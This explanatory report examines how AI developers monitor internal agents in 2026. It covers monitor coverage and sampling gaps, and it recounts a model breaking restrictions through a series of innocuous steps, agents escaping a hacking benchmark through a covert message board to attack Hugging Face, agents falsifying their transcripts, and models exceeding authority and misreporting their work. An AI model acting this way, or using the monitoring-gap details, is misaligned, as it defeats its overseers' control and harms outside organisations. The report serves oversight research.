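Trusted monitoring addresses the first worry, but an older or weaker monitor may miss more. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has studied this by giving agents a hidden task alongside an ordinary one and asking another model to spot it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the experiment, which measured how the relative strength of the two models affected detection. A developer that always picks its oldest model may therefore get a monitor that is more trustworthy but less accurate.

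In the spring of 2026, Anthropic chose a compromise, using its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to monitor its most capable one, Claude Mythos Preview. Both belong to the Claude family. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether Claude models might cover for each other and finds it unlikely.

Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing that Claude models had already scored. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling or other methods that did not depend on the scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed and no sign that a model had tampered with a score on purpose. In a small set of separate tests, Anthropic made Mythos Preview the monitor and gave it a chance to overlook another copy's bad behaviour. The model did nothing concerning, but Anthropic concedes that the scenarios were probably not very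 realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading. The human reading is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a Claude model to judge Claude models.

### Anthropic's filters and the 50 trajectories people read

Anthropic uses two main monitors for its internal agents, and both read the agents' chain of thought. The first receives only what the agent writes. It reads all output from the most widely used agent tools, and 5 percent of other output that includes reasoning and shows signs of tool use. The second also receives the instructions and material given to the agent. It reads everything the first one flags, a quarter of the actions from those widely used tools, and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use.

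Anthropic tested the second monitor on several kinds of material.

| Material | Share the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Agents attempting a hidden side task, with reasoning | 97% |
| Transcripts that staff made in an internal attack exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 |
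| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor did best on the synthetic transcripts and worst on the internal ones. Seven cases are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits GovAI's concern that planted attacks may be easier to catch than real ones. The first monitor also missed some synthetic material. When researchers had a model write reasoning as a misaligned agent, the monitor flagged only 72 percent of the examples, partly because it sometimes ignored a harmful action that the agent had considered and then rejected.

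Most of the second monitor's flags never reach a person. A further set of filters discards 95 percent of them, another AI process summarises the rest, and researchers read around 50 trajectories a week. Suppose the monitor checks 100,000 transcripts in a week and flags 1 percent of them. The filters would reduce those 1,000 flags to 50, which is about as many as the researchers can handle. If the agents' workload doubled and the number of researchers stayed the same, the filters would have to discard a larger share.

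GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag an attack but not how often the attack then gets through the filters to the researchers. Anthropic did run one small test of this, mixing the five transcripts from the internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five transcripts, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 percent to more than 99 percent.

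The filters have also removed real incidents. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the filters dropped them before the system reported them to anyone, probably because Anthropic had designed the filters to favour the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. The same system did alert researchers to several of the model's most dangerous actions, and to instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. These findings are better evidence of the system's value than any match with employees' reports.

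When researchers at Anthropic learn of a problem, they report it on the company's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic says staff are less likely to pursue rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident, and that it has not evaluated the quality of these investigations. The State Department's handling of arms violations shows how such discretion can go wrong, although Anthropic's staff have the advantage of a complete transcript.

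A different problem is that sampling can miss bad actions. In the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent, the second monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of drawing any single bad action. If an agent took 100 bad actions there, the sample would still have an 82 percent chance of missing them all. The first monitor's 5 percent sample is much more likely to catch bad actions, provided that the agent's own words reveal something wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next assessment, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. The assessment also describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored.

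By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier work had missed evaluations, where the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has added a real-time monitor to its internal security evaluations. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

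Human reviewers can also be the weak point. In a separate check on the exercises it uses for training, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty exercises in use for longer. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms tend to expect another one. GovAI sensibly asks for the share of planted attacks that reviewers escalate, because a reviewer may dismiss an attack even when an excellent monitor has flagged it.

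### Google DeepMind's insider-threat approach

Google DeepMind published its plan in June 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes an approach borrowed from cybersecurity, in which the company treats a powerful agent like an employee who might be working against it. For planning purposes, it assumes that the agent could be misaligned and actively try to escape oversight. This is a more cautious starting point than OpenAI's in March, when OpenAI relied on the observation that its models were mostly trying to finish their tasks.

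The plan sorts threats into three categories. "Loss of control" includes an agent setting up a hidden copy of itself outside the company's monitoring, "work sabotage" includes quietly degrading safety research, and "direct harm" includes stealing a model or destroying important systems. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue* (2026), the company closely modelled this taxonomy on ATT&CK, a catalogue of hostile behaviour in cybersecurity maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. A list like this helps a company see which kinds of misconduct its monitors have never been tested on. A similar list for Golden Sentry would have shown an obvious gap in its monitoring for misuse.

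Google DeepMind's cautious assumption is sensible even though OpenAI mostly found agents that were too eager to complete their tasks. Clumsy agents are much easier to catch than careful ones, so a monitor would find mostly clumsy agents even if both kinds existed.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

All the evidence above comes from companies describing their own systems. The main outside check is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026 and covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR accepts no payment for such work, though its *Featured Research* notes that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models.

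METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. This is moderately reassuring, but someone has to notice a problem before the company can investigate it, and monitoring is meant to detect such problems.

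According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

The researcher, however, had an advantage that an AI agent would not have had, because the monitors could not read the researcher's notes. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the notes, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same thing. An agent has to do its difficult planning in the chain of thought, where the monitor can see it. METR based this partly on information about how the companies had built their models, which showed that the most capable ones could not reason at length without writing it down.

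METR's reassurance applies to the models of early 2026. It also depends on the chain of thought being a reasonably accurate record of the model's reasoning, and on companies continuing to build models that need to reason this way.

### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing chain of thought

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a "substantial" decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to its documentation for Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to the definition quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

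OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says these results came largely from tests in which the model had been told to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the problem may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

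These qualifications matter because being able to hide something when told to is different from choosing to hide it. But in March, OpenAI argued that evasive agents would be caught because they seemed unable to control their chain of thought. That argument is much less convincing for Astra. OpenAI itself now says it needs ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning. The detectors it introduced in August, which examine models' internal activity, are one example.

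The cause of the lost monitorability is disputed. Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, in which the model can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its thinking can happen outside the text. OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss to this design, though the commentator who reports that claim in *GPT-6 Astra* doubts it. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried more that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

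The loss of monitorability also makes OpenAI's encouraging results for Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could happen if Astra misbehaved half as often and the monitor was equally good at catching it, or if Astra misbehaved just as often and the monitor's detection rate halved, for example from 80 percent to 40 percent.

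The first explanation is more plausible for misconduct that shows up in the agent's actions, because a monitor can detect a deleted file whatever the chain of thought contains. It is less plausible for misconduct such as deliberate underperformance, where the action looks like an honest mistake and only the reasoning would reveal the intent. OpenAI could learn more by having people closely examine a random sample of the tasks the monitor did not flag.

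## An OpenAI model that lost and regained internal access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model in the first half of 2026. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. It also did things that OpenAI had not allowed and that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It did so months after first granting access, while the 38 Jeeps held back from Guatemala were still in storage after nearly four years.

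### What the model did

Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then followed the contest's instructions.

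OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission but could not take the idea back, because other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The leak did little obvious harm.

In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. After a security check blocked its first attempt, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together broke the restriction. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought, that it was doing this to get round the check, so anyone who read the log would have understood what was happening. A model that did not reveal its purpose would be harder to catch, which is why the less revealing chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra matters.

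### Judging the whole trajectory

Many controls on agents deal with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Suppose an employee may spend up to $500 without approval and buys a $3,000 machine in seven parts. A clerk would have to read the month's receipts together to notice the problem, because each receipt is within the limit.

OpenAI's new monitor assesses an agent's actions together as its trajectory develops, checking for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, which may stop a harmful sequence before its last step. The coding-agent monitor that OpenAI described in March also reviewed whole trajectories, but only after the agent had acted.

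The user then examines the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users know the task best, so they are well placed to recognise a false alarm, but they also want the task finished and may have been waiting days for it. The rule OpenAI adopted in August for training and evaluations is safer in this respect because it brings in the safety and security teams.

The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often "without weakening the safeguards". That is possible if the company removes only false alarms, but it would need to repeat its tests after each change to know that it had removed nothing else.

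OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to remember better. This may have been as important as the monitor, since a model that has forgotten a restriction can break it without trying to evade anyone.

### The evidence for restoring access

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.

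The replay was a sensible way to check whether the updated safeguards worked on known failures. But OpenAI had used those failures to improve the safeguards, so better results on them are unsurprising. A harder test would use incidents that the people building the safeguards had never seen. OpenAI also gave no counts, and "considerably more" could mean a rise from 2 catches in 20 to 12, or to 19. The replays were not exact copies either, because the model does not always make the same choices, so some of the original misconduct may never have recurred.

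The severity ratings are debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Both caused little damage, partly through luck, and a reviewer who graded them by what could have happened might have rated them higher. OpenAI was grading its own model while deciding whether to restore its staff's access, so it would help to have outsiders grade the same cases without knowing the company's ratings.

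OpenAI's other evidence is that, several weeks after access resumed, it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards. Unlike the replay, this period included situations that nobody had thought to test. The result is more reassuring if the model misbehaved often before. If it had seriously circumvented a safeguard about once a month, three weeks without an incident would occur about half the time even with new safeguards that did nothing. OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate or the number of sessions since access resumed.

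A clean record also depends on what the company could observe. From 21 July, the day after OpenAI published its account, researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining its internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that, for GPT-5.5 and stronger models, the monitoring could cover only about 75 to 94 percent of what agents did inside the company. They also found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

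The estimate covers OpenAI's agents generally, and the company may have monitored this model more closely. But someone who read in March that OpenAI monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic would hardly have expected that estimate.

The evidence reasonably supported OpenAI's decision to restore limited access while keeping the power to withdraw it again. It would have been weak support for a public release. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra was a much larger test than the July replay.

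### Other decisions on access in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back other models and training runs during the year, for a variety of reasons.

| Decision | Finding that prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training, February | The model was gaming its rewards | Training resumed from an earlier version |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, summer | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
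| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions in tests | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |

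Each company made its own decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The company that hopes to sell the model therefore also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that AI companies should have outsiders check whether their evidence supports their claims about risk. Redwood would like to do such reviews itself, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

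The summer pause at OpenAI was partly about a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and cleared the model for release. Most customers would not get its advanced cyber capabilities, and a monitor would pause or stop tasks that looked unauthorised.

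Clearing a model for release just after rating it more dangerous is defensible if the safeguards have improved more than the danger has grown. OpenAI's best evidence was a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations. A model can evidently improve a great deal on the kind of failure its developer has just studied and get worse on another.

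In the September case, OpenAI's staff responded slowly to a prompt alert. On 20 September, a research model in a training run that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. Either the system had not given this alert the highest priority, or the staff took far longer than the 30 minutes the August rule allows.

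OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, with internet access barred. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This was a better test than the July replay because the agents were looking for new weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded the exercise had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. A determined agent might still find a harder way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* dates the company's disclosure to 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not question the evidence before the restart.

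Persistence was again part of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The bar for internal use may therefore be lower, although the long-running model had caused its trouble inside the company. Still, OpenAI gave up a major product launch because of its own test results, whereas American officials kept approving arms sales to recipients under investigation.

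Anthropic's summer pause followed failures that its tests had also missed. The company acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. While its riskier training environments were paused, it built a monitor for them. Monitoring models during training is harder than monitoring finished ones, because a model that loses rewards whenever the monitor catches it may learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping. Anthropic says it modified the monitor to avoid encouraging this.

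Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes and found that models had made use of configuration mistakes but had not compromised any outside systems. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's account, points out that this finding does not rule out failed attempts. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that it had seen no "serious" circumvention does not rule out minor circumvention. Failed attempts and minor circumventions are useful evidence about how a model behaves with more access, so both companies should publish how many they found.

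### How users give agents more autonomy

Most decisions to give an agent more autonomy are much smaller than these, such as a user changing a setting so that the agent stops asking for permission. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose as they gained experience.

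This looks like growing trust, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they wanted. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as it appears in The Greek Courier, makes this point itself. People whose agents caused trouble may also have stopped using the product, leaving a more satisfied group of experienced users.

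Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did. This suggests that they had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In January, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used them every day, and that use would cost more than $600 a day at customer prices. Much of this growth must have come from staff giving agents more work, even as the company was pausing some of its most advanced models. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone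 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Interrupting an agent works only while someone is watching it. The longest sessions in Anthropic's study lasted more than forty minutes, but OpenAI expects long-running models to work for days or weeks. Nobody will watch most of that work, so the monitor has to detect the problem first. The user then has to take the warning seriously, perhaps after dozens of sessions without a problem.

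## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and incidents found later in logs

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but the company did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

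The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, and it relied on isolation to keep them harmless. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. In its incident report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part.

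### Notes on an internal server

The agents had only a few tools, including Artifactory, a server from which they could download software packages. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the server, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May, they were using this improvised message board to share what they had learned, and some had reached the internet.

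The agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way, and training had sometimes rewarded them for finding another way. They did not start with a plan to attack anyone. The same thing happened in July. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks (22 percent), and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Anyone deciding which runs to watch most closely could have started with the unsolved tasks.

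### Who knew what before the attack

OpenAI's report describes several groups of staff who each had part of the picture.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Agents went on using the server |
| 27 June | On-call security staff | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the board and moving through the network | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
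| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders took the server offline and OpenAI rebuilt it |
| Early July | Leaders responsible for detection and response | They were not aware of the message board or how much it mattered | Tests resumed on 7 July |

The first two rows are failures to act on what had been detected. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the right test and saw what the agents were doing with the server. Detection also failed in part, because agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June and the responders apparently did not notice this until 5 July. By then the server had crashed under the agents' traffic.

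Hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working, which would help explain the decision to let the run continue. But OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an assigned target, and the responders could see agents communicating and going beyond their targets.

In July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a flaw in a server. It sensibly removed a shared password, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Rebuilding the server also erased the messages. But the research model had been in training while the earlier message board was in use, and it kept the habits it had learned there. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

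Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for incidents still did not. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Months before the attack, two employees emailed some executives a more general warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the models' release on schedule, according to a New York Times article republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The newspaper saw the messages, but its sources for the claim that no extra security followed are unnamed employees. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal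 channels for them. The two employees did not predict this attack, but their emails make it harder to call the lack of monitoring in tests an oversight.

### From the attack to the attribution

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own systems, and that afternoon ran their first commands on one of its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from control of part of a single server to administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

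Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. It uses an AI model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after the first break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify which model the agents used.

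Hugging Face's investigators first gave more than 17,000 recorded actions to commercial AI models to analyse. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This slowed the investigation of an attack by agents that were running without such safeguards. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

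Later in July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the stated length of the campaign and its description of the datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to the timeline, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

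On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It evidently did not yet suspect its own agents. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, which staff traced to ExploitGym.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents broke further into OpenAI's own cloud systems. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August had already been in force, the agents should not have got that far.

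On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The credentials linked the two investigations much as a serial number links a recovered weapon to its buyer. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

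OpenAI says the monitoring it has since extended to tests would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing. But as with the July replay, OpenAI was checking its safeguards against failures it had already studied. A page also helps only if somebody stops the run, which staff did not do in June. The new rule gives them less discretion to let a run continue, although they were slow to stop one in September.

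### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at its offices over three visits and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 7 July. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

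The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating. Many of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how this scorer worked. Expecting to be monitored led these agents to look for ways to deceive the monitor instead of behaving. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

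OpenAI puts more emphasis on a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. The outside researchers had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60 percent, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 percent, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not check these classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

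Agents often wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The researchers searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing. None of those agents tried to do so. A developer running many agents together therefore can't assume that one of them will report the rest. But a person or model reading these transcripts at the time would have had plenty of evidence of what the agents were doing.

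### Falsified transcripts

Some of the records were unreliable. Agents developed a way to make a transcript show a different action from the one they took, and Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 percent of those they reviewed. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned one word returned a test message instead.

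Nearly all of the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so 7 percent is not the share of all OpenAI's agents that falsified their records. If OpenAI had started 20,000 agents and only these 96 had falsified their records, the share would be about 0.5 percent. But 96 is a minimum, because the researchers could have missed more careful falsification. At least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

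Agents had to prepare before they could tamper with their transcripts, and those preparations remained visible there, as did their reasoning. A reviewer who read the whole transcript could therefore see that an agent had gained the means to falsify it, but could not be sure which of its later actions were real. The researchers saw no agent erase what was already in its transcript, though they could not rule it out.

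OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors read, but the researchers found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements could both be true if the company's monitors read a separate, unaltered log. Neither report explains the difference, and the researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs on the same day. Their finding is more specific, so it is safer to assume that at least one stored version of the record was wrong in places.

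### The inquiry's terms and limits

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the researchers. One question, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the incident or how training had produced the behaviour. Three topics from METR's previously published outline for such an inquiry were left out, including whether this incident belonged to a wider pattern.

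As a result, the inquiry did not examine why a team that saw unauthorised internet access in May did not get it stopped, or why staff let the June run continue. The evidence on those decisions comes from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to reporters. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. This makes the redactions less worrying, though readers have to trust the researchers on this point.

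Wijk and colleagues worked on METR's usual unpaid terms, with about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. They acknowledge that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Most investigators who depend on voluntary access probably feel the same pressure, and few admit it.

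The researchers got better data as the inquiry went on. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have relied on a small sample selected by the company under investigation.

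A more serious limit is that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the model but were not confident they would have detected it.

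The researchers used a model that had a part in the attack to read the text, which affects some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from fairly mechanical searches, which the researchers could test. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, depends much more on the model's judgement. People could not have read so much text in six days, but a model with no part in the attack would have been a better choice for at least some of the reading.

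Since then, the debate has shifted to whether outsiders will get this much access again. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the beginning of October, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the inquiry. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter in which the three say they fear OpenAI may use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope".

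Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. The company replied that all three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Whatever the reason, employees who help with the next inquiry may be more careful about what they share.

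### How long other incidents took to surface

After the attack, OpenAI used newer methods to search for misconduct in millions of stored records of reasoning and actions from past training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. In one training run, agents had also become much more likely to share data with one another without permission. The records existed before the attack, but OpenAI discovered these trends only when it knew what to look for.

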